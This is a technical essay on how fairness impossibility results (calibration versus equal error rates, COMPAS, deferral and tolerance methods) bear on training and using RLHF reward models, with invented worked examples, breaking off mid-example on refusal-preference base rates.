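# What impossibility results from algorithmic fairness imply for reward model design

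## How reward models are trained and where groups enter

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use it to train or steer a language model towards responses with a high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Algorithmic fairness studies the scores that institutions give to people, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will repay or that a defendant will be arrested again. One might want a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance in every group, and also want the score's mistakes to fall equally often on each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no score can do both except in two special cases. A reward is also a score, and the people who judge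 responses, receive them and appear in them all belong to groups. Whether the theorem applies to rewards depends on how developers produce and use them.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is trained on comparisons. A developer samples two responses to a prompt and shows both to an annotator, who picks the better one. People find this easier than grading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater who couldn't say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often still pick the more accurate of two. Some teams collect rankings and split them into pairs. For each prompt used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

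The usual way to turn these choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard version. If the two responses have rewards r1 and r2, then

P(annotator prefers response 1) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a large gap gives near certainty. The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the log loss,

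loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

averaged over all the comparisons.

Suppose the two responses currently have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator picks the first response. If the annotator does, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picks the other one, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. If 100 annotators compare this pair and 60 choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.60, which means a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Training will therefore narrow the gap from 0.8 towards 0.41. More generally, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimising the log loss amounts to matching the predicted win probabilities to the win rates in the data. Training thus pushes the model towards calibration, but only of its predicted probabilities for pairs of responses.

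The reward of a single response has no such meaning. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, as Lambert notes. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so one could also add 5 to all the rewards on one prompt, subtract 3 from those on another, and fit the data equally well. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether a response with a reward of 2 on a medical question is better than one with a reward of 1 on a poem. A trained network will still rank the two, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, but no annotator checked that ranking.

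The formula also assigns only one reward to each response, so it treats a 60–40 split as noise around a shared judgement. That may be right if the 40% were careless, but it's a poor description if they wanted something different. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) define the win probability as the share of a population of annotators who prefer one response to the other. They argue that when annotators disagree, fitting a single reward is a way of combining their preferences, not just estimation.

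Outcome reward models learn from labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and they output a probability of correctness directly. Developers use them mostly for mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Generative reward models write a judgement in words. *RRC* (2026) treats generative models and models that output a score as the two mainstream designs. According to Lambert, generative models tend to do worse on benchmarks for reward models. He also says that much of the training of current language models has moved to tasks with automatically checkable answers, which leaves learned preferences to govern style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

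### What developers do with the reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, so developers also keep the policy close to a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. The policy π maximises

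E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the policy's own responses. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability from one response to another, a point that Halpern and colleagues stress. The arbitrary constants do no harm here: adding 5 to every reward on one prompt leaves the best policy for that prompt unchanged.

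A developer can also use best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples N responses to a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the highest-reward responses, often chosen from 10 to 30 or more per prompt. Lambert compares two ways of choosing them in a toy example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt gives every prompt one place in the new training set. Taking the five highest rewards overall gives one prompt two places and another none, because its best response scored only 0.6. The second method compares rewards across prompts, but the comparison data don't determine how those rewards compare. If the prompts that dropped out came mostly from one group of users, that group would lose its share of the training set, possibly only because of an arbitrary constant.

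Thresholds have the same problem. A developer may want to block any response whose reward falls below some value, or pass it to a human reviewer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such uses may need an added calibration step, which converts rewards into probabilities. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead sets a zero point during training. Annotators may reject all the candidates for a prompt, and this option has a reward of zero by definition, so a positive reward means that a response is acceptable for that prompt. Both approaches lead to a yes-or-no decision that can accept a bad response or reject a good one, and the fairness criteria were made for such decisions.

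### Annotators, people described, and users

Annotator groups are groups of people who judge responses. Suppose a student asks whether to leave the family business, and one reply favours the student's own wishes while the other favours the parents'. Annotators in two countries read both replies, and 80% pick the first in one country but 30% do in the other.

Described groups are the people whom responses are about. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests reward models on BBQ, a set of questions about people from named groups, including old people, Muslims and transgender women. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers that blame the older of two people for lost keys, the harm would fall on old people, regardless of who asked the question or annotated the data.

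User groups are the people who receive the responses. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 comparisons in White Mainstream English, converted them into African American Language with a set of rules, and ran 17 reward models on both versions. The share of pairs in which the better response got the higher reward fell by 4 percentage points on average. (They converted the responses along with the prompts, so the figure mixes the dialect a user writes in with the dialect the user gets back.)

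*Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, distinguishes only between direct users, who supply the preference data, and affected parties. This distinction is too coarse for reward models, whose preference data typically comes from crowd workers. Mire and colleagues note that these annotators are often unrepresentative of the people who use the finished system.

The distinction matters because the fairness theorems assume a population in which each case has one group and one true label. User groups fit that assumption well, since each prompt comes from a user. Described groups fit it roughly, although one response can mention several groups or none. Annotator groups don't fit it, because each group gives its own label to the same response. Checking whether a reward is equally accurate for two annotator groups therefore means comparing the same score with two different labels.

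### The fairness criteria

An invented example is enough to define all the criteria. A developer has 100 responses for users in group a and 100 for users in group b, and has converted each response's reward into a score, which is the probability that the response is acceptable. Each response also has a trustworthy verdict on whether it was acceptable. For simplicity, every score is either 0.8 or 0.3, and the developer sends only the responses that score 0.8.

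| | Score 0.8, acceptable | Score 0.8, unacceptable | Score 0.3, acceptable | Score 0.3, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Group b | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 |

The score is R, the group is G, Y = 1 if the response is acceptable, and D = 1 if the developer sends it. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | G = g), is the share of its responses that are acceptable. Here it is 60% in group a and 40% in group b.

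Calibration within groups requires that a score mean what it says in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and group g.

The example's scores are calibrated in both groups. Among responses with a score of 0.8, 48 of 60 are acceptable in group a and 16 of 20 in group b, which is 80% in each. At 0.3, the counts are 12 of 40 and 24 of 80, or 30% in each. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that calibration matters in practice because anyone acting on the scores would have an incentive to treat the groups differently if equal scores meant different things in different groups.

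Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration within groups. A given score must imply the same chance of a positive label in every group, but the chance need not equal the score. In symbols, Y ⊥ G | R, meaning that once the score is known, the group adds no information about the label. Replacing the scores 0.8 and 0.3 with 5 and −2 in every group would break calibration but preserve sufficiency. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) prove in the *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* that any sufficient score can be converted into one that is calibrated within groups by applying the same function to every group's scores. Sufficiency is the more sensible requirement for raw rewards, which aren't probabilities.

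Equalized odds starts from the label and asks about the decision. The true positive rate and the false positive rate must each be equal across groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The example fails by a wide margin. The developer sends 48 of the 60 acceptable responses in group a (80%) but only 16 of the 40 in group b (40%), so users in group b lose more good answers. It also sends 30% of the unacceptable responses in group a and about 7% in group b, so users in group a receive more bad ones. Separation extends the requirement of equal rates to the whole score distribution, R ⊥ G | Y.

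Balance is the weaker version that Kleinberg and colleagues use in their theorem. It requires only that the two groups have the same average score for acceptable responses, E[R | Y = 1, G = g], and the same average score for unacceptable ones, E[R | Y = 0, G = g]. Balance also fails here, because acceptable responses average 0.70 in group a and 0.50 in group b, and unacceptable responses average 0.45 in group a and 0.33 in group b.

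Demographic parity ignores the labels and requires equal selection rates, P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b), or equal average scores. In the example, the selection rates are 60% and 20%. Independence, R ⊥ G, extends the requirement to the whole score distribution. Barocas and colleagues describe how a company can satisfy this criterion and still do harm by hiring from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) nonetheless applies the criterion to reward models, requiring nearly equal average rewards across groups that each have their own distribution of prompts. This comparison is unreliable with Bradley-Terry rewards because the groups' prompts differ, so a gap in average reward may reflect either worse treatment or an arbitrary offset in the reward scale for those prompts.

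The conflict between these criteria drew public attention in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending that Broward County, Florida, used in pretrial release decisions. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrests over the following two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, accused the journalists of statistical errors and defended the score by appealing to predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating is about equally reliable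 in both groups. ProPublica's own counts largely support this, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with such a rating had a new arrest. The two sides also disagreed about where to draw the line for "higher risk", and ProPublica had a good answer on this point. When it counted only "high" scores, the gap in false positives grew to three to one, according to its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Both sides were mostly right, but about different criteria. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, ProPublica had shown that balance failed and Northpointe that calibration held. The base rates in ProPublica's counts were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants.

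The theorem rules out having both properties when base rates are that far apart and the score is that far from perfect. The label in that case recorded whether the police arrested someone, whereas a reward model's label comes from people choosing between two texts. Those people may disagree, and the resulting score changes which texts the policy writes. A designer needs to know which of these properties a reward model can have together under those conditions.

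## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for positive cases and balance for negative cases all at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The proof applies whether the score comes from a human judge or a neural network, and it holds even if the score takes the person's group into account or includes some randomness. A developer therefore can't avoid the conflict by giving the reward model information about who the user is.

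### A proof with two lines

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a geometric version of the proof. Take a group with base rate m and a score R that is calibrated in it. Two averages describe the score's errors:

FP = E[R | Y = 0], the average score of unacceptable responses, and

FN = E[1 − R | Y = 1], the average amount by which acceptable responses fall short of 1.

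If every score were 0 or 1, these would be the ordinary false positive and false negative rates. Balance means that both are equal across groups.

Now look only at the responses with some score s. By calibration, a share s of them are acceptable and a share 1 − s are not. The unacceptable ones each add s to the false positive total, which comes to (1 − s)·s per response. The acceptable ones each add 1 − s to the false negative total, which comes to s·(1 − s). The two amounts are the same at every score, so they are the same overall:

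(1 − m) · FP = m · FN, or FN = ((1 − m)/m) · FP.

On a graph with FP on the horizontal axis and FN on the vertical axis, all the calibrated scores for a group lie on a line through the origin with slope (1 − m)/m, where m is the group's base rate. The slope is 1 at a base rate of 50% and about 1.86 at 35%. Balance requires both groups to be at the same point, but two lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, which represents a perfect predictor. The far end of each line is the score that gives every response the group's base rate, which is calibrated but useless. Among calibrated scores, the more accurate ones lie closer to the origin.

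If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide. Balance is then possible, but it also requires the score to be equally accurate for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving everyone the base rate as their score always works. Whether a more informative score works depends on the data. If the score must treat identical cases identically, deciding whether such a score exists is NP-complete, so it is probably intractable for large problems.

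An invented example shows the conflict in numbers. A reward model's calibrated scores are all 0.8 or 0.2, and each group has 100 responses.

| | Score 0.8, acceptable | Score 0.8, unacceptable | Score 0.2, acceptable | Score 0.2, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a (base rate 50%) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group b (base rate 35%) | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60 |

Acceptable responses have an average score of 0.68 in group a and about 0.54 in group b. Unacceptable ones average 0.32 and about 0.25. A given score corresponds to the same probability of being acceptable in both groups, but group b has fewer responses that score 0.8, so a larger share of its acceptable responses score 0.2 (15 of 35, compared with 10 of 50 in group a).

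Adding points to group b's scores would break calibration. The developer could instead train a more accurate model for group b. If that raised the average score of group b's acceptable responses to 0.68, then by the formula its unacceptable responses would have to average 0.32 × 0.35/0.65, or about 0.17. But the gap between the two groups' average scores for unacceptable responses would then grow from 7 points to 15.

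### How large the gaps must be

One can derive the size of the gaps from the same facts. Let t be the average score of acceptable responses in a group and u the average score of unacceptable ones. A calibrated score averages m over the whole group, so m = m·t + (1 − m)·u. Subtracting group b's equation from group a's gives

m_a(t_a − t_b) + (1 − m_a)(u_a − u_b) = (m_a − m_b) · (1 − (t_b − u_b)).

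The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps that balance is supposed to eliminate. The right side is the difference in base rates multiplied by how far the score is from perfectly separating acceptable and unacceptable responses in group b. In the example, this is 0.15 × 0.70, or about 10 points. If the base rates differed by only 2 points, an equally informative score would have an average gap of about 1.4 points, which few people would notice. So how much the theorem matters in practice depends heavily on the difference in base rates, which someone has to measure.

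Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose all three properties hold to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positive cases average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

The exact theorem is strict, but the approximate version weakens quickly as the allowed error grows. For an error of 1%, f is about 0.105, so either the base rates must be within 10.5 points of each other or positive cases must have an average score of at least 0.895. For an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, so the approximate theorem rules out nothing for groups whose base rates differ by less than 32 points.

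### The same conflict for yes-or-no decisions

Alexandra Chouldechova derived a similar limit for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive decisions that are correct. For a filter, this is the share of the responses it lets through that are acceptable. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then

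FPR = m/(1 − m) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The acceptable responses that get through make up m(1 − FNR) of a group's responses, where m is the share that are acceptable. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV unacceptable responses also get through. The false positive rate is the product of these two quantities divided by 1 − m, the share of responses that are unacceptable. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

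In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants if PPV and FNR had been equal across the two groups. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mostly because the false negative rates also differed.

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPV. Suppose a filter lets through every response that scores above 0.5. If most of those score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the filter will be right about 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, even though every score is calibrated. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) proves that a single cutoff for all groups can't in general equalise PPV. The cutoff discards the differences between scores on the same side of it, and the information lost differs by group. A developer with perfectly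 calibrated rewards could therefore run a filter that has neither equal PPV nor equal error rates, the two criteria in the COMPAS dispute.

### Any two of the three notions conflict

Barocas and colleagues had identified conflicts between each pair of independence (equal score distributions), separation (equal score distributions given the label) and sufficiency (equal meaning of a given score). Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, restate them and strengthen the one between separation and sufficiency. When base rates differ:

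- Independence and separation leave only a useless score. Under separation, the same share T of acceptable responses and the same share F of unacceptable ones score above any given cutoff in both groups. The total share above the cutoff is mT + (1 − m)F. Independence requires this total to be equal too, which is possible only if T = F. The score then has nothing to do with the label.
- Separation and sufficiency leave only a perfect score. Replace each score s with f(s), the chance that a response with that score is acceptable. The new score is calibrated and still satisfies separation, so the two-line proof applies to it.
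- Independence and sufficiency leave no score at all. The average of f(s) in each group is that group's base rate. Independence makes the averages equal, so the base rates would have to be equal as well.

The conflict between separation and sufficiency applies to raw rewards, since neither property requires the reward to be a probability. So a developer can't avoid the conflict by leaving the rewards uncalibrated.

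Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate the minimum unfairness of a useful decision that approximates both independence and separation. Usefulness in each group is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Unfairness is the gap between groups in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Unfairness is then at least the usefulness in either group times the difference in base rates. In a population like the invented one, with base rates 15 points apart, a filter that passes 80% of acceptable and 20% of unacceptable responses in one of the groups has an unfairness of at least 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 points.

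### No finite checklist certifies fairness

The main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola implies that testing a reward model against a finite list of fairness criteria cannot settle whether it is fair. In the theorem, each criterion requires some function of the data to have the same average in both groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, then for every finite list of criteria they satisfy, there is another they violate.

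Suppose every response for group a has a reward of 1, while half of the responses for group b have a reward of 0 and half have a reward of 2. Both groups have the same average reward, but the average squared reward is 1 in group a and 2 in group b. Other groups may match on both averages, but some other function of the reward will distinguish them. The general proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the groups differ in the direction of that vector. Each criterion checks one direction, so a finite list of criteria always leaves some directions unchecked.

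The theorem holds even when base rates are equal, so it is broader than the classical results. But it is weaker than it sounds, because it treats any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. Users in two countries will always ask somewhat different questions, and much of that difference harms nobody. A developer who cares about five particular criteria can check those five. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge a similar point when they show that d criteria are enough to certify every linear combination of d features. They also found that the unchecked difference can shrink fast. On the COMPAS data, the difference left after the two most informative criteria was too small to measure. Still, the theorem implies that passing a set of bias tests doesn't prove that no untested bias remains.

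### Withholding information to equalise one error rate

A developer who insists on calibration can still equalise one kind of error across groups. Pleiss and colleagues allow this to be any weighted sum of FP and FN. Along a group's line of calibrated scores, the sum rises steadily from zero for the perfect predictor to its maximum when everyone is given the base rate. The developer can therefore move the group with the lower sum up its line until the sums match.

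The method is to discard information at random. For a fraction α of the better-off group, chosen by lot, the developer replaces the score with the group's base rate, where

α = (cost in the worse-off group − cost in the better-off group) / (cost of the base-rate score in the better-off group − cost in the better-off group).

In the invented example, suppose the developer wants acceptable responses to score equally well in both groups. FN is 0.32 in group a and about 0.46 in group b, and giving every response in group a the base rate would raise its FN to 0.50. So α is 0.137/0.18, or about 76%, which means that about three quarters of group a's responses would have their real score replaced with 0.5. Acceptable responses would then average 0.54 in both groups, but unacceptable ones would average 0.46 in group a and 0.25 in group b, a gap three times as large as before. For group a, best-of-N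 sampling would often be picking among responses with the same score.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that, unless the developer can improve the original scores, any other calibrated score with equal costs makes at least as many errors as this method. They still object to the method because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and hurts people at random within the better-off group. Equalising a second, different cost as well is impossible unless prediction is perfect.

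Experiments by Pleiss and colleagues had mixed results. When they predicted incomes, they could equalise false negatives for women and men, but the gap in false positives grew. When they predicted heart disease, the weighted error rates for middle-aged and older patients were already nearly equal, so the adjustment made predictions only slightly worse. With COMPAS, they could not equalise false positives, because the score for white defendants would have had to be less accurate than one that gave them all their group's base rate. They conclude that the most meaningful improvement in that case would be a better score for the group with more errors, from more data or more informative features.

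The levelling down remains even without calibration. Matsui Smola and Smola computed the most informative decisions with exactly equal error rates on three datasets, each split in ten ways. In all 30 cases, equalizing the error rates made decisions less informative for the group that was easier to predict, bringing them down to the level of the other group, which lost nothing.

### Equal errors at one cutoff

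In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibration for the score but equal error rates only for the decision based on it. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not cover this case because it applies to a single output that must meet both requirements.

This works in the invented example if the developer passes every response that scores at least 0.5. In group a, the developer picks 38 of the 50 responses at 0.8 to pass and moves the other 12 in with the low scorers. In group b, all 25 responses at 0.8 pass, along with 6 of the 75 at 0.2, again chosen at random. About 61% of acceptable responses and 15% of unacceptable ones now pass in both groups. The developer then gives each of the four sets of responses its true rate of acceptability as its score:

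| | Responses that pass | Score | Responses that don't pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 38 | 0.80 | 62 | 0.32 |
| Group b | 31 | 0.68 | 69 | 0.20 |

These scores are calibrated in both groups, and the cutoff of 0.5 gives the groups equal error rates. Balance still fails, as it must, because acceptable responses score 0.61 on average in group a and 0.49 in group b.

The developer has to know the cutoff in advance. In this example, a cutoff of 0.75 would be feasible only if no responses passed, because under equal error rates group b's passing responses can score at most 0.68. Reich and Vijaykumar give exact conditions under which a cutoff is feasible, and more informative data makes them easier to meet. Their method can also cover a range of cutoffs, but it is then feasible less often and its scores are less accurate. Predictive values remain unequal. In the example, 80% of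 the passing responses in group a are acceptable, compared with 68% in group b.

In their tests, the method removed the error gap from COMPAS at a cutoff of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender who approves only people with at least about a 90% chance of paying their bills. Using the most accurate scores, the lender approved 80% of creditworthy people with higher education and 66% of those without. Using the adjusted scores, it approved 73% of both groups, and its loss rose only from 0.517 to 0.532. When the scores left out sensitive features, which is a common practice, the lender approved only 60% and 52% of the two groups, and its loss was higher, at 0.591.

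A safety filter with a fixed threshold could use this method. Best-of-N sampling has no fixed threshold, because whether a response is selected depends on the other responses in the batch.

### Deferring some decisions

A developer can also leave some cases undecided and send them to a human reviewer. Canetti and colleagues show that the remaining decisions can then have equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups. The developer defers cases until the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups, so using the same cutoff for both treats them alike.

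In the invented example, the developer could defer 25 of group a's responses at 0.8 and 25 of group b's at 0.2. Each group would then have 25 responses at 0.8 and 50 at 0.2, and 40% of each group's remaining responses would be acceptable. With equal base rates, the theorem would no longer rule out having both calibration and equal error rates on the remaining responses.

The impossibility result still applies to the process as a whole when some decisions are deferred to a reviewer. Canetti and colleagues stress that the reviewer's decisions count too, and that the combined system can't equalise all four rates unless the theorem's exceptions hold. Deferral mostly makes sense if the reviewer is much more accurate than the score, and it can leave the reviewer with many decisions. On COMPAS data for 5,278 defendants, equalising all four rates among the decisions that weren't deferred meant deferring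 about 25% of decisions when the developer deferred the same share of each group, and about 36% when the developer deferred only Black defendants' cases.

The cases to defer are often those where the score leaves the least doubt. In the COMPAS experiments, most deferrals came from the extremes of the score range. In the invented example, half of group a's best responses would have to wait for a reviewer. Canetti and colleagues also tried deferring only the uncertain cases in the middle. This deferred less than 20% of decisions but equalised only the predictive values, and the resulting rule was much stricter for Black defendants. Waiting is also harmful in itself, and it may harm one group more, as when a delayed loan hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one.

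### Tolerances above zero

Few developers need error rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, ask how much becomes possible if the groups may differ by a few points. They first consider false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, each of which may differ by up to γ. If the base rates differ by d, with d at least 2γ, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that are compatible with these limits is

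4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

With a tolerance of 5 points, the formula gives 75% when the base rates differ by 20 points and 100% when they differ by 10. It overstates what is achievable because it counts combinations that no real model could reach. Equal accuracy is also easier to combine with equal error rates than equal PPV is. For PPV, Bell and colleagues had to count solutions by computer. At a tolerance of 5 points, they found many when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%.

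The invented example fits this pattern. Suppose the developer passes 37 of group a's responses at 0.8, all 25 of group b's at 0.8, and 2 of group b's at 0.2. The PPV is then 80% in group a and 76% in group b, the true positive rates are 59% and 58%, and the false positive rates are 15% and 10%. Every gap is below 5 points, although the base rates differ by 15. To keep the gaps this small, the developer rejects 13 of group a's most promising responses.

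Bell and colleagues also tested the idea on five real datasets, including exam results, loans and diabetes diagnoses. They used an optimiser to search for lists of people with nearly equal error rates and PPV across groups. It succeeded for at least one list length in 29 of 32 combinations of task and group. One failure was a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural and 9% for urban students. These results are limited evidence for reward models, because the optimiser was given the true labels, which a reward model has to predict. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make such selections.

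Tolerances also become harder to meet as a developer checks smaller groups. Bell and colleagues prove that splitting groups further, such as by both race and sex, never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it.

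## Whether the theorem applies to pairwise comparisons

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues rules something out only when base rates differ between groups. In the examples so far, each label described a single response as acceptable or unacceptable, and one group had a higher share of acceptable responses than the other. But most reward models train on comparisons, where the label records which of two responses the annotator preferred. The base rate of that label depends on the order in which the developer lists the two responses.

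### Randomly ordered pairs

Suppose a developer stores each comparison as a first response, a second response and a label Y, with Y = 1 if the annotator preferred the first. If a coin flip decides the order, the preferred response comes first half the time, so the base rate is 1/2 for every group of users, even if the groups ask about different things and have different tastes. Annotators may favor the response that appears first on their screen, but this doesn't affect the base rate if the developer randomizes the order within each pair again after they choose.

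Equal base rates are one of the theorem's two exceptions, so calibration and balance can both hold here. A model that scores every comparison 0.5 has both properties, but developers want to know whether a useful model can have them too.

Pleiss and colleagues give formulas for the average errors of a calibrated score at any base rate. They don't discuss comparisons, so what follows is a derivation from their formulas and not a result they state. Let S be the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response, which is σ(r1 − r2) in the Bradley-Terry model. If S is calibrated within a group, then in that group

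E[S | Y = 1] = E[S²] / P(Y = 1) = 2E[S²] = 1/2 + 2Var(S).

The first step follows from calibration, because a share s of the comparisons with score s are positive, and each of those adds s to the total. The last step uses E[S²] = Var(S) + 1/4, which holds because S averages 1/2. The same reasoning gives an average score of 1/2 − 2Var(S) among negatives.

The variance of S measures how sharp the scores are. It is zero if the model scores every comparison 0.5 and reaches its maximum, 0.25, if every score is 0 or 1. For calibrated scores, balance therefore holds exactly when the scores are equally sharp in every group. The two halves of balance also become a single requirement, because any gap between groups' average scores among positives comes with an equal and opposite gap among negatives.

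If the developer only looks at which response has the higher reward, swapping the order of a pair turns a false positive into a false negative, so the two error rates are equal and the positive predictive value is the model's accuracy. Two groups with equal accuracy then have equal error rates and equal predictive values, a combination that is generally impossible under Chouldechova's formula when base rates differ. The 4-point fall in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured on African American Language is therefore a gap in all of these rates.

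### The price of equal sharpness

Take two groups of users with separate prompts, so that the developer can adjust one group's scores without touching the other's. Group a's preferences are easy to predict. The model gives one response a 90% chance in every comparison, and it is right 90% of the time. For group b, both figures are 70%. Each group has 100 comparisons in random order:

| | Score | First preferred | Second preferred |
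|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| Group a | 0.1 | 5 | 45 |
| Group b | 0.7 | 35 | 15 |
| Group b | 0.3 | 15 | 35 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and both base rates are 50%. The score variance is 0.16 in group a and 0.04 in group b, so positives have an average score of 0.82 in group a and 0.58 in group b, a gap of 0.24 that violates balance for the positive class.

The developer could close the gap by withholding information from the better-off group, as Pleiss and colleagues do. Under their formula, the developer would have to score (0.42 − 0.18)/(0.50 − 0.18), or 75%, of group a's comparisons as coin flips. The model would then pick the preferred response in only 60% of group a's comparisons, a lower share than for group b.

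In theory, the developer could use a less drastic method: reverse the model's prediction in a random quarter of group a's comparisons, then report every score as 0.7 or 0.3. These scores are calibrated and match group b's in both accuracy and balance, but probably no one would release such a model.

Giving up calibration is less absurd. If the developer reports 0.6 and 0.4 for group a instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the average among positives also falls to 0.58, and every ranking stays the same, so best-of-N sampling would choose the same responses. But a score of 0.6 in group a would now correspond to a 90% chance, and the reward gap used in reinforcement learning would shrink from 2.20 to 0.41.

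Calibration and balance still conflict, but a score can satisfy both if it gives up some accuracy. The loss depends on how much the groups differ in predictability, and is zero if they are equally predictable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version for equal base rates, showing that unless the most accurate calibrated score is already balanced, every balanced one is less accurate. The loss grows quickly. If the model were right 75% of the time for group a and 70% for group b, the average scores would differ by only 4.5 points, but closing that gap would mean withholding 36% of group a's scores.

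For pairwise comparisons, imbalance between groups is a reasonable warning sign, but balance is a poor target. Before accepting the trade-off, a developer should find out why group b is harder to predict. The training data may contain too few of its comparisons, in which case more data would improve group b's scores without changing group a's. Or the people in group b may really split 70–30 on these responses. In that case 0.7 is the right score, and I can't see why fairness would require group b's scores to have the same spread as those of a group that mostly agrees.

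In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under fairness constraints on comparisons. They always list the preferred response first, and this choice of label changes what the constraints mean. Their "demographic parity" constraint limits how much the model's average probability for the preferred response can differ between groups. In the example, those averages are 0.82 and 0.58. With randomly ordered pairs, the same numbers are the average scores among positives, so the constraint is a form of balance. Demographic parity in the usual sense would require equal average scores over all randomly ordered pairs, which any Bradley-Terry model satisfies automatically because the average is 1/2 in every group.

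Choi and colleagues' version of equalized odds is also unusual. If the preferred response always comes first, there are no negative examples, so they condition on whether the model ranked the pair correctly. They want rewards that are both calibrated and fair, which the theorem permits here. But by the formula above, a model that fully achieved calibration and their first constraint would have to be equally sharp for every group.

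### Where unequal base rates return

Shuffling the order of responses within each pair equalises the base rates of the label "the annotator preferred the first response" across groups, but it doesn't change how the model treats anyone. When a refusal is compared with a compliant answer, for example, the two responses have fixed roles, and the natural label is "the annotator preferred the refusal". Its base rate is the share of prompts that people think the model should refuse, which can easily differ between groups of users.

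In this invented example, each group has 80 such pairs, and the score is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the refusal:

| | Score 0.9, refusal preferred | Score 0.9, answer preferred | Score 0.1, refusal preferred | Score 0.1, answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a (base rate 40%) | 27 | 3 | 5 | 45 |
| Group b (base rate 20%) | 9 | 1 | 7 | 63 |

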